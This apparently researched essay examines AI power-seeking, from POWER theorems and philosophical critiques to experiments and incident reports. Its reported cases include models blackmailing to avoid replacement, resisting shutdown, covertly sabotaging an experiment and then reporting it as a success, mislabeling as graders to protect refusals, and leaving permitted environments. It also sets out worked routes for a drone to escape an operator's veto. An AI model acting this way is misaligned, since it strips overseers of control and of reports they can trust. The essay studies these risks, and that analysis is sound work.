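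Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, looked for conflict between agents with unrelated goals. They put two simulated agents, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI, into a 31-cell maze and gave each its own random rewards. The human agent first learned the best policy for each of its goals without an AI to contend with. It then kept that policy fixed while the AI agent learned the best response to it.

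The researchers then calculated both agents' POWER for every pair of positions and measured how the two numbers varied together. A correlation of 1 would mean that what helped one agent always helped the other, and −1 that it always hurt. Every correlation was negative:

| Discount factor | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
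| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

When the agents couldn't share a cell, each could block the other's way. This slightly reduced conflict between short-sighted agents, because both had fewer options when side by side and so benefited from keeping apart. Blocking increased conflict between far-sighted agents. The AI agent had its highest POWER where it could soon shut the human agent into a dead-end corridor. This advantage appeared rather suddenly as the discount factor rose above about 0.9, which surprised the researchers.

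The corridor is a good example of one agent benefiting from another's helplessness without having a goal that opposes it. The negative correlations between agents that could share cells are weaker evidence. Harris and simonsdsuo attached rewards to pairs of positions, so whenever one agent moved, the other faced a completely different set of rewards. If each agent's rewards had depended only on its own position, agents that could pass through each other would not have affected each other, and the correlation would have been zero.

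The human agent was also at an artificial disadvantage because it could never adapt to the AI. The correlations describe which positions were valuable to each agent, not how often one obstructed the other. Harris and simonsdsuo call their findings existence proofs based on anecdotal examples. They also found that the conflict disappears when the two agents have identical goals.

### Useful, pursued and catastrophic

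The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that any of this shows AI to be an existential risk. His paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates three claims that people often treat as one. The weakest is that power would help with many goals. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power. The strongest is that they are likely to pursue so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity. An argument for existential risk needs the strongest claim, and he thinks the usual arguments support only the weakest.

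Thorstad uses bank robbery to show that an agent may not pursue everything that would help it achieve its goals. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want some money and influence, but very few want to rule the world.

This is a good objection to any argument that assumes a system will pursue whatever is useful to it. But Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he has other values that outweigh the money, and a machine might not have such values. A utility function that counts only map squares gives no weight to fairness or the law. Thorstad replies that advanced systems needn't be given such crude goals. He asked GPT-4o, now an old language model, what it would do as a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he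 asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

A refusal in conversation is weak evidence about what an agent will do during a long task. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face could probably have explained why it was wrong to break into another company's systems. Thorstad's argument that the degree of misalignment matters is stronger. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea has the wrong goal but threatens nobody. To be catastrophic, a system would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans, or care so much about something else that it would disempower them anyway.

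A military has reason to worry long before an AI system tries to disempower humanity. Drones that ignore an order to return could start a war without any such aim. Thorstad rightly argues that avoiding shutdown is different from seeking catastrophic power, but for a commander, a weapon that nobody can recall is already a serious failure.

### Dreamland and the trouble with counting

Thorstad also uses an example he calls Dreamland to challenge the counting of goals. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep. The agent can move freely among them but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there.

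Suppose the depot in the small world has 20 rooms, each with its own random reward, and nothing outside the depot changes. The robot now has 24 resting places, 20 of them in the depot, so the best one is in the depot for five goals in six, up from one in five.

Thorstad sees two possible responses, both of which cause problems. If agents would enter Dreamland, people could make them safe by building a Dreamland and telling them about it. If a clever agent would see that all the ways of counting sheep are much the same, then the number of states doesn't predict its behaviour, and it no longer matters that shutdown is only one state.

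The best reply is to stop treating every state as equally likely to matter. Most goals that people give machines concern the outside world, such as supplying a hospital or capturing a ridge. Dreaming, even in twenty different ways, is as useless for those goals as being switched off, so the machine has the same reason to avoid both. This reply preserves the conclusion, but it relies on an assumption about which goals machines will have, and the theorem was attractive partly because it seemed to need so few assumptions.

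Thorstad makes a similar point about people in his other example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a villain, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he might do creates many more permutations that would make him a villain, but it doesn't make him any more dangerous. Likewise, a machine's actual goal comes from its training, where rewards aren't assigned at random.

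Turner and colleagues had accepted part of this. They wrote that if we know only that a reward function is arbitrary, we should expect power-seeking, but that designers usually try to specify a good one. They warned that it may still be hard to find a reward function without bad incentives. Turner and Tadepalli's extension shows that the same training method could produce either kind of behaviour depending on the reward people give it, but it doesn't establish which rewards people will choose.

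An order to hold the ridge at D always makes the robot avoid the depot, while an order to return to the depot never does, so the share of four in five doesn't predict what any real machine will do. Military designers don't choose goals at random, and many of the goals they have reason to choose require a machine to stay in action and hold what it has taken. For those goals, the share may understate the incentive to gain power.

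Gallow gives another reason to doubt that an AI that wants to keep its options open would take over. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that superintelligent agents may tend to preserve their options, but that disempowering people could close some off by leaving fewer agents to interact with. He also distinguishes keeping an option from making it as secure as possible. A machine might want to keep a bridge open without wanting to eliminate everyone who could destroy it. Gallow concludes that showing that agents will seek power in a troubling way requires saying more about what those agents want.

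### What would make an attempt worthwhile

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith believes that AI could disempower humanity, but he agrees that people often leave this part of the argument vague, as he says he did in earlier work. In an essay on when to worry, he sets out what must be true before an AI "goes rogue", his term for seeking power in harmful ways that nobody intended.

To seek power in pursuit of another goal, an AI must be able to make plans, and those plans must drive its behaviour for long enough to take effect. It must also consider a plan that involves going rogue. Its motives must include some concern for outcomes in the world, over a period long enough to gain the power and use it. For example, an AI with ten minutes to finish a piece of code would gain little from hacking other computers if that took an hour.

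Lockheed Martin's dogfighting agent, whose flying policies looked about two seconds ahead, falls far short of these conditions. Carlsmith thinks AI agents already meet many of them, at least weakly, because companies want assistants that can do long, complicated tasks. He is less sure about incentives. He compares an AI's best rogue option with its best alternative to decide whether going rogue would be rational for it.

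His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would then have to live on the run. Her choice depends on how much she wants the money in those circumstances, how happy she is in her job, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. In a simplified form, the value of her rogue option is

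*p* × (pay-out − cost of the route) − (1 − *p*) × cost of failure,

where *p* is the chance of success and she measures every cost by her own values.

The same reasoning applies to a machine ordered to leave a valley it has captured. In this example, obeying is worth 5 to the machine and keeping control is worth 10. Deceiving its operators subtracts 2, so successful disobedience is worth 8, while a failed attempt is worth −6. With an even chance of success, disobeying is worth 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 6, or 1, which is less than 5, so the machine leaves. With a 99% chance, disobeying is worth about 7.9, and the machine stays. If deception subtracted 6 instead of 2, disobeying would be worth only about 3.9 even with a 99% chance, and the machine would leave.

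The same machine with the same goal can therefore be safe or dangerous depending on its opportunities. Carlsmith distinguishes motivation control, which shapes an AI's goals, from option control, which shapes what it can do. He thinks researchers have focused too much on extreme versions of each, and points out that societies prevent crime both by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it hard to get away with.

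If an AI could take over very easily and in many ways, most of these terms would stop mattering. It would have little reason to fear failure, and it could probably find some route that its scruples didn't rule out. Even a slight preference for having the power would be enough to motivate a takeover. This agrees with Tarsney's result about near-absolute power, and it explains why incentives could get so little attention in older writing about AI risk, which often focused on a single machine far stronger than everybody else.

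Carlsmith considers it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI would have such an advantage if progress were very fast. But he doesn't assume it would, because that AI would face rival systems and earlier models that people had set to guard it. Those guards, however, might cooperate with the AI they are watching or independently stop taking orders.

### When power is already the goal

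We don't need instrumental convergence to explain why a designed power-seeker seeks power. If its makers reward it for POWER, the robot in the small world chooses B every time, and we don't need to count how many other goals would lead to the same choice. Thorstad's objection that we can learn little about an actual goal from a random one doesn't apply either, because the makers chose the goal and know it includes power. There is also no gap between finding power useful and pursuing it, although other parts of the goal could still outweigh power.

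His distinction between some power and catastrophic power applies in full. A machine that values control of one valley until dusk has no use for a continent. Dreamland might even work on a machine whose formula counts its options, since 20 rooms would give it more options than the four places on the B side, but it wouldn't work on a machine that counts map squares.

Carlsmith's questions about incentives also apply to an AI designed to value power. It may never try to gain power if its odds are poor, its time horizon is short or its scruples are strong. But it has reasons to gain power besides valuing it for its own sake, because power it already has can help it get more. Carlsmith compares this to people who value money for its own sake and also use it to start businesses that earn them more.

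## Power-seeking left behind by training, and how it is traced

Training may also leave a system valuing power for its own sake, even if nobody wrote power into the reward. This could happen if gaining power helped it earn reward across many tasks. Such learned power-seeking is harder to find than a power term in the reward formula.

### Why a reward is not a goal

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever in the network led to high scores, without giving the network a copy of the reward function. It also strengthens habits that merely accompanied the behavior the designers wanted.

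Other kinds of training have the same problem. OpenAI cites an image classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of the signs of disease. A language model may similarly learn to pursue whatever it expects its grader to reward. OpenAI calls this reward-seeking and notes that the grader's approval could be the model's final goal or a way to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding modification. In the second case, behaving well during training would be a way of keeping power.

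*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a small example from a maze game. The maze contains keys and chests, and opening a chest takes a key. The agent earned reward only for opening chests. Its training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The researchers then put it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which were the ones it already had.

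A key is a simple kind of power because it is valuable only for what it lets the agent do. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares the best behaviour for a mouse that values only chests and for one that also values keys. The two behave almost alike when there are 3 keys and 10 chests, but the mouse that values keys makes long detours when there are 10 keys and 3 chests.

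Suppose a mouse holds three keys and is about to open three chests worth 1 point each. Fetching a fourth key first would add six steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, that delay reduces the value of the chests by about 6%, which lowers their total value by at most 0.18 points. A mouse that values only chests will leave the key, but one that values a key at more than about 0.18 points will fetch it, even though there is no fourth chest to open.

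Survival equipment can have the same effect. In an experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents collected apples in a world with monsters and could pick up shields for protection. An agent trained in 25-step games kept gathering shields in 200-step games, and it collected fewer apples than an agent trained on the longer games. Training in 100-step games was enough to fix the problem, since these included times without monsters when the agent could learn that shields are sometimes useless.

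If a military program's simulated training exercises all end at the moment of victory, the program never experiences a situation in which more strength is useless. As a precaution, designers could let some exercises continue after the enemy surrenders and reward the program for standing down. The maze and apple agents were tiny compared with today's models, so they show that this kind of mistake can happen but don't show how often it will.

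### Turner's argument

Alexander Turner, who led the work on POWER, argues that AI agents may come to value power in this way. His argument has six premises:

1. People will set up AI systems to carry out tasks autonomously and reliably.
2. Doing so will reinforce behaviour that gets tasks done reliably, and that behaviour will generalise.
3. Gaining power is part of many tasks.
4. The AI will complete those tasks by gaining power.
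5. Training will therefore reinforce power-seeking actions again and again.
6. The parts of the network that this strengthens will probably give priority to power for the AI itself, not just for its user.

He concludes that the AI will probably seek power for itself when it can. In another version, he says only that there is a decent chance it will.

Companies are already doing what the first premise describes, and the second is the ordinary purpose of training. How far a behaviour generalises depends on the training, as the shields show. The third premise applies more to some work than to other work. A translation program can do its job without gaining power over anything, while a program that learns to capture ridges gains ground every time it succeeds. The fourth premise could fail if the system finds a different route or its trainers penalise routes that involve too much power. If the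 fourth holds and the trainers reward results, the fifth follows.

The sixth premise is the weakest. Suppose training rewards a program for capturing ridges on a commander's orders. The program might learn to take ridges when ordered, to take them for its commander, or to take them regardless. All three earn the same reward as long as the commander keeps ordering it to capture ridges. Turner himself stresses this ambiguity. He wants an AI to gain power for its user when the task requires it, but feedback on its actions can't distinguish that motive from a desire to have power for itself. He therefore favours feedback based on what happens inside the network. The ambiguity shows that training could produce the wrong motive, but not that it probably will.

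Turner's examples are mostly mundane. An agent might reserve slightly more computing power than it needs, just in case, or skim some of its user's earnings into its own account. A more dangerous agent might copy itself to another computer cluster and explain that this protects the user's interests. It wouldn't need a long-term plan, and it might care about its user. He compares this behavior to flattery in chatbots, which he thinks arises because agreeing with people has repeatedly earned approval.

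One critic saw no difference between this and ordinary instrumental power-seeking, arguing that spare computing power is like insurance and that an agent facing unpredictable tasks would be foolish to go without it. The critic also argued that every agent must at some level stop reasoning and act, as a muscle contracts without reasoning. Turner replied that the agent as a whole would want power, not each small part of the network. The strengthened parts would lead the agent to seek power without serving any larger plan.

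Another commenter suggested that a system that has usually succeeded by gaining power might gather too much of it when the best strategy needs little. This makes the dispute easier to test, because a modest reserve fits both views, but a reserve whose drawbacks outweigh any possible benefit fits only Turner's. Turner's own two predictions are less useful. He expected agents to be easy to steer towards power and to seek it in unfamiliar situations without any larger plan, but the critic thought both were already true of existing models for other reasons.

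Some evidence supports the idea that rewarded behaviour can spread. The Decoder reports on an Anthropic experiment with a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment, although nobody had rewarded it for sabotage. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in conversation, but it kept misbehaving in programming work. Because the experiment concerned cheating, it doesn't show whether rewarded power-seeking would spread in the same way.

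### Blackmail to avoid replacement

Researchers have also tested language models that were not told to seek power. The best-known test is Anthropic's 2025 agentic misalignment study. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes how the researchers gave a model a fictional scenario and access to an invented company's emails. In many cases, the model defended its earlier goal against the company and against its own possible replacement.

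In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) recounts the episode that attracted the most attention. Claude 4 could infer from the emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

*Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* puts the blackmail rate for leading models in that study at 80% to 96%. It tested seven smaller models in the same scenario. Gemma 3 12B blackmailed in 28% of runs, Ministral 8B in 18% and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B in 3%, while three others never did. Ministral's rate rose to 68% when three added lines encouraged it to use all available information, including personal information.

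The blackmail may have been a means to another goal. But in Anthropic's study, some models blackmailed when threatened with replacement even without any conflict over goals, which hints at a preference for survival itself. The effect of three lines of permission on Ministral gives some reason to doubt this, since a strong final goal would probably depend less on such encouragement.

Recent Claude and GPT models hardly ever blackmail in this scenario, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and some DeepSeek models have still done so in more than 90% of runs. Part of the improvement may come from the models recognising a famous test, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 has explicitly done. Anthropic's lower rates are still encouraging, but a new scenario would better show whether the improvement is general.

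### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested 13 models on a simpler conflict. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, the model received a notice that using the command again would shut it down. According to Thorstad, Palisade's Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

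Telling models to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to comply even if this interfered with its task, but only 2% of the time when told that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a Google DeepMind team looked for the motive behind this behaviour. They ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times for each version of the instructions. They counted anything other than immediately requesting the next problem as non-compliance, even a brief look at other files.

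| Instructions about shutdown | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| A notice may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all else, with directions for complying | 100% |
| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the task | 100% |

With the clearer wording, o3 and OpenAI's o4-mini also complied in every run. The team concluded that the models had resisted because nobody had told them which of two conflicting instructions mattered more. In the runs where Gemini resisted despite a warning, its reasoning always mentioned completing the main task or saving its progress.

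A commenter objected that this is exactly how instrumental convergence works. On this view, the model resists shutdown because it would prevent the model from finishing its task, and clear instructions merely outweigh that reason. One of the researchers replied that resisting shutdown to finish a particular task differs from a general tendency toward self-preservation left behind by training. The commenter thought no separate tendency was necessary, because the same reasoning would lead a smarter system to preserve itself in many more situations.

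The commenter is right that the experiment doesn't remove the worry that models may seek survival as a means to other goals. But it is evidence against these models strongly valuing survival for its own sake, because all three shut down every time after submitting their answers, when staying on could no longer help with the task. The team accepts that a weak preference could still exist. Even zero failures in 1,000 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

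The models may also have treated the whole situation as a puzzle. In 89% of the cases where Gemini failed to comply after an advance warning, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. The team didn't consider its clearer instructions generally reliable, and small changes to the environment might bring the resistance back.

Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but he warns against drawing large conclusions from a single task in which resistance harmed nobody. He also notes that the resistance came mostly from Grok 4, and that the results for the other 12 models might count as evidence against widespread resistance. This is a fair judgement about AI in general, but it is less reassuring for a commander, who would be relying on one particular model and could not count on it behaving like those 12.

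### Newer models with other motives

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new failures in newer models. In one simulation, researchers at an AI company were about to run an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on its internal states. The AI agent working on the project had objected, but the project leader overruled it and restricted its right to post comments.

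Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. In one, it replaced a file so that the experiment would have no effect, reported that the run had succeeded, and admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked directly. Most other models also interfered at least sometimes but told the team. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, openly intervened in 13 of 20 runs.

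The samples are small, so 11 cases in 20 runs fit a true rate anywhere from about 34% to 74%, and a model with none in 20 could still have a rate of 16%. The researchers had also searched for scenarios in which particular models would fail, so the results don't rank the models fairly. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini generated text saying that it might be in a test. It concealed its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8.

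By interfering, Gemini took control of a decision the team had reserved for itself, which is power-seeking in the broad sense. But its earlier objections suggest that it interfered to protect the other model. A system that valued control for its own sake would also have a reason to interfere with experiments it had no objection to, so running the same scenario with a harmless experiment would help distinguish the two motives.

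Lynch and colleagues came closer to such a comparison by testing models that graded other models. Each grader read a transcript in which Claude had refused an instruction, usually on ethical grounds, and had to state whether Claude had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant". The researchers kept the transcripts the same and changed one sentence about how the company that made the grader, such as Anthropic, would use the labels.

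| Stated use of the labels | Wrong labels from Claude Mythos Preview | Wrong labels from Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| "Non-compliant" answers will discourage refusals | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| "Compliant" answers will strengthen refusals | 16.7% | 3.3% |

When the labels had no stated use, Mythos Preview gave the wrong one 27.8% of the time. In one case, it wrote in its reasoning that "non-compliant" was the literal answer, but gave the opposite label to prevent future models from learning not to refuse.

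The grader used its small amount of power over future models. Because the wrong labels became much rarer when the stated consequence changed, the models most likely gave them to preserve a particular behaviour. A general tendency to seek influence would not explain why the direction of the influence mattered so much. The transcripts may also have made Claude more likely to mislabel, since they concerned mass surveillance and the welfare of AI systems, which Claude models often treat as morally important.

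Wording also affected the results. A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's wrong labels from 85.6% to 6.7%, but the model then gave no valid label in 75.6% of calls, mostly because it refused. With the original definition and the option of declining, it chose the wrong label in only 4.4% of calls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still chose the wrong label in 26.7%, which is harder to excuse because it could have declined.

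Models have also protected one another from shutdown, which University of California researchers call "peer preservation" (Fortune, 2026). This was more common when a model had information that other models existed in the scenario. Self-preservation can't fully explain the behavior. The researchers suggest that models may be copying the way people protect one another, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents.

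### Offering power that is no use

None of these tests directly measured whether a model values power for its own sake. A more direct test would offer power that can't help with the task. Suppose a language model schedules supply trucks for a brigade. Its final delivery has arrived, and its instructions make clear that no more work will follow. The system then offers the model control of a second depot's trucks if it delays its own shutdown slightly.

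Let *u* be the help that control would give with the task, *v* the value the model places on power itself, and *c* the cost of accepting. A model that weighs these accurately accepts when

*u* + *v* > *c*.

Once the task is finished, *u* is 0, so the model should accept only if *v* is greater than *c*. The testers can then roughly estimate *v* by raising *c* until the model refuses. Similarly, how long a detour the mouse in the maze will make for a useless key indicates how much it values keys.

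A model may accept for other reasons. It may expect another task despite its instructions, like the critic's insured agent, or think it would be impolite to refuse. To check for this, testers could offer something equally useless that gives no power, such as old weather maps. A model that takes the maps as readily as the trucks probably doesn't value the trucks for the power they give. Testers should also offer the trucks during a delivery that needs them, to check that the model recognises what they can do.

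A single acceptance would be weak evidence even with a fairly accurate test. Suppose one model in 100 values power for its own sake. Models that do accept 60% of the time, and the others accept by mistake 5% of the time. Out of 10,000 models, 60 that value power and 495 that don't would accept, so a model that accepted would have only an 11% chance of valuing power. If better controls reduced mistaken acceptances to 0.5%, the chance would rise to 55%.

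A refusal doesn't prove much either. The model might value power, but less than what it would have to give up to accept this offer, or it might treat the offer as a likely test. Testers would need to repeat the offer in varied settings and look for a pattern, preferably in systems that seem real to the model but can't do harm.

### Reading the reward, watching the model and looking inside

Investigators can look for learned power-seeking in three places.

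| Method | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the reward code | Finding power that designers rewarded, deliberately or by accident | The learned goal isn't in the code |
| Testing behaviour | Finding what a system does in chosen situations | Testers may miss the dangerous situation, or the model may recognise the test |
| Inspecting the network | Finding goals that a model doesn't reveal | Results are hard to interpret |

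The reward code is the obvious place to look for designed power-seeking, because an engineer would need only minutes to spot a bonus for holding ground. In the maze, though, the code would reward chests but not keys, so reading it would falsely reassure the engineer. The code still helps in choosing tests, because an engineer can ask what always accompanied reward during training and then build a situation in which the two are separated.

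To inspect a network, researchers start with its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' activations before and after additional training on a narrow subject. The differences showed readable traces of that training even in the first few words of random text. When the researchers added these differences to the model's activations, the model produced text that resembled the material used in the additional training.

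That helps investigators find a goal that somebody has planted with a short course of extra training, but it helps less with learned power-seeking. A preference that built up gradually over many kinds of task might not leave such a clear trace, and investigators wouldn't necessarily have an earlier version of the model without the preference to compare it with. Tools that succeed on planted goals may therefore do worse on goals that developed gradually.

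In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could find a hidden objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the exercise. One group trained a language model to exploit known biases in a reward model (a program that scores answers during training) and not to reveal this objective. Other teams then had to find out what was wrong with the model without knowing what the first group had done. They could run behavioural tests, inspect the network and analyse the training data.

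Several teams identified the objective and the biases the model was exploiting. But their success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team that had none failed. A military that buys a finished model may also lack this data, so getting access to it could matter more than another week of testing. The exercise was easier than a real investigation in one respect, because there was definitely an objective to find.

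A model that doesn't hide its behaviour is easier to catch. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that its usual pre-release audits could detect a model trained to sabotage the company openly. The company's audits later failed to warn of serious misbehaviour that nobody had deliberately introduced.

### Anthropic's investigation of four real incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had entered real outside systems during security exercises. The models' task was to find a piece of secret information on a practice target. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it to them. Nobody had asked them to access anything else, so the question was whether they had some other goal.

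The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and later widened the search to roughly 481 million. It found four incidents and no others as severe. Its investigators used four methods on the first three, and Anthropic listed the weaknesses of each:

- They read the models' written reasoning, which may leave things out.
- They interrupted copies of a transcript to question the model. Its answers changed with the wording.
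- They edited the evidence in a transcript and ran the model again from that point, although an edited transcript can't perfectly reproduce the original conditions.
- They used tools that translate activations into words. These tools sometimes invent explanations.

Anthropic trusted the written reasoning and the answers most, mainly because researchers have more experience with them. This is reasonable but carries a risk, because the investigators also wanted to assess the model's honesty.

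The investigation led Anthropic to revise its account of the incidents. In July, it had described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything was simulated. In September, it said it should not have relied on what a model wrote to make such strong claims about what it believed.

The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5. Investigators showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for only 1% of its actions. At one decision point, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 11% of runs, which rose to 88% when the evidence that it was real was stronger. It still acted outside its permitted environment about 45% of the time, much as before. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the public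 internet stopped the original plan every time.

Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified what they were doing, and had recklessly persisted with the task even when it could cause harm. It found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task, coordination with other agents or attempts to evade oversight. Mythos 5's search for money fits this explanation well. It was instrumental resource-seeking in a real environment, because the model needed money to pay for a phone number and needed the number only to get an account for the exercise.

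Other models' behaviour gives more direct evidence about motive. An unreleased research model lost contact with its practice target and went looking elsewhere. Investigators reran it from that point, adding an instruction that it could end an impossible task without penalty, and it gave up within four turns in every run. When they reran it from a later point, where it was already questioning whether its surroundings were real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of runs. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but another configuration error prevented it.

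A system that wanted access for its own sake would have had a reason to continue, so these results fit a drive to finish the task much better than a desire for power. Mythos 5 is a different model, though, so they don't settle the question for it. A more direct test would be to let Mythos 5 complete the exercise and then see whether it keeps access it no longer needs.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. The rate at which it touched the company's systems fell from about 69% to 23% with a notice that access was not permitted, and to 0% with a direct instruction to stay out. This looks more like carelessness about permission than a desire to escape control.

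The evidence from inside the networks was the least certain. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5's reasoning described the environment as simulated, a translation tool gave some indication that the model represented it as real. Anthropic treated this as a weak sign that the model's statements might not match its internal state, and did not firmly claim that the model had lied. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something.

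The conclusion about motive is therefore fairly well supported, but it rests on a lack of evidence for other goals. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome because it was investigating its own products. It has given METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

Anthropic found no single origin in training for the biased reasoning, and milder forms of it did not become more common as training went on. It suspects that flawed training exercises that reward cheating contributed to the models' tendency to break out of their permitted environments. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of its released models attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs.

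Anthropic probably made Mythos 5 worse by leaving some training exercises out of the final version. In these exercises, which it had in early versions, the task was impossible and the model earned reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic left them out partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and it now considers this a mistake. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, the released model averaged about 4.1, while a version trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8.

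Newer models did better, but the concern remains. In a simulated version of the exercise that could not be solved within the rules, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

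## How a battlefield goal leads to means nobody chose

When a military gives a system one kind of power as its goal, it can also give the system reasons to seek other kinds. Suppose the designers choose holding a valley as the goal. Extra fuel, a spare radio channel and the neighbouring brigade's drones would each make the system more likely to hold it, so the system has reason to seek them even though the designers didn't choose them. Seeking control of the valley is then designed power-seeking, while seeking these other resources is unplanned.

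The means nobody chose can also harm the system's own side. A system scored only on enemy losses or captured ground treats everything else, including friendly forces, as either a help or a hindrance to that score. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes a hypothetical system that has to reduce the enemy's presence and measures its success by how little gunfire it detects. It begins to attack construction sites and fireworks. It could also improve its score by stopping its own side from firing.

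### The drone that attacked its operator

The best-known story of this kind never happened. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the U.S. Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, and Vice's *AI controlled drone goes rogue, kills human operator in USAF simulated test* quotes the society's record of his talk. Hamilton described training a drone in simulation to find and destroy surface-to-air missiles, with a human operator making the final decision to attack. In his account, the drone earned points by destroying missiles, and it killed the operator because the operator's refusals sometimes kept it from earning them. When the trainers took away points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

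After the story spread, Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke". He said he had been describing a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that the simulation had taken place. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) found no evidence that the events took place, and no details of where the thought experiment came from. Hamilton still maintained that the Air Force wouldn't need to run the experiment "in order to realise that this is a plausible outcome".

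Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was more sceptical. "I don't think it could have happened the way it was described," he said in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* (2023). Paul Scharre, author of several books on military AI, told the same outlet that reinforcement learning often produces surprising behaviour, but rarely because a program understands its controller and turns on him. More often, the program follows its directions literally or exploits a flaw in its reward. One of his favourite examples is a program that learned to pause Tetris just before the last brick fell, so that it never lost.

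Hamilton's incentive and Scharre's doubt are compatible. A program trained by reward can learn to destroy its operator without understanding what an operator is, but only if the simulator allows it and doing so stops the vetoes. The program must also try this often enough during training to learn that it raises its score. Engineers who build an air-combat simulator have little reason to make the operator a possible target. A planner with a good model of the world wouldn't need to try it first, because it could predict the result, as Russell's coffee robot does with its button.

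### What a veto costs

Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each strike and its operator vetoes 30% of the targets it proposes. The drone earns an average of 7 points per proposed target if it obeys the vetoes and 10 if it can ignore them.

If the software blocks any strike that the operator has vetoed, the drone can't ignore him, but it can still gain 3 points per target by preventing any veto from arriving. Attacking the operator might take as long as striking one ordinary target, so the drone would lose 7 points and recover them after three more targets.

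A penalty for killing the operator has to exceed everything the drone could gain by doing so. Ignoring the time the attack takes, the gain is 60 points on a mission with 20 targets and 300 points in a campaign with 100 targets. A penalty of 100 points is enough for the mission but not for the campaign. Even with a huge penalty, the drone could destroy the communication tower instead and gain the same 3 points per target. If the designers penalise destroying the tower too, the drone could fly behind a hill where the radio doesn't reach, or fire before the operator has had time to answer.

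All these routes work only if silence counts as permission, which Hamilton's story leaves open. If the drone can't fire without a yes, killing the operator reduces its average from 7 points to 0, and so does destroying the tower. The drone then has a reason to protect both. Requiring a yes is a much better safeguard than a list of penalties, although it fails if the drone can forge the yes or get it from somebody else.

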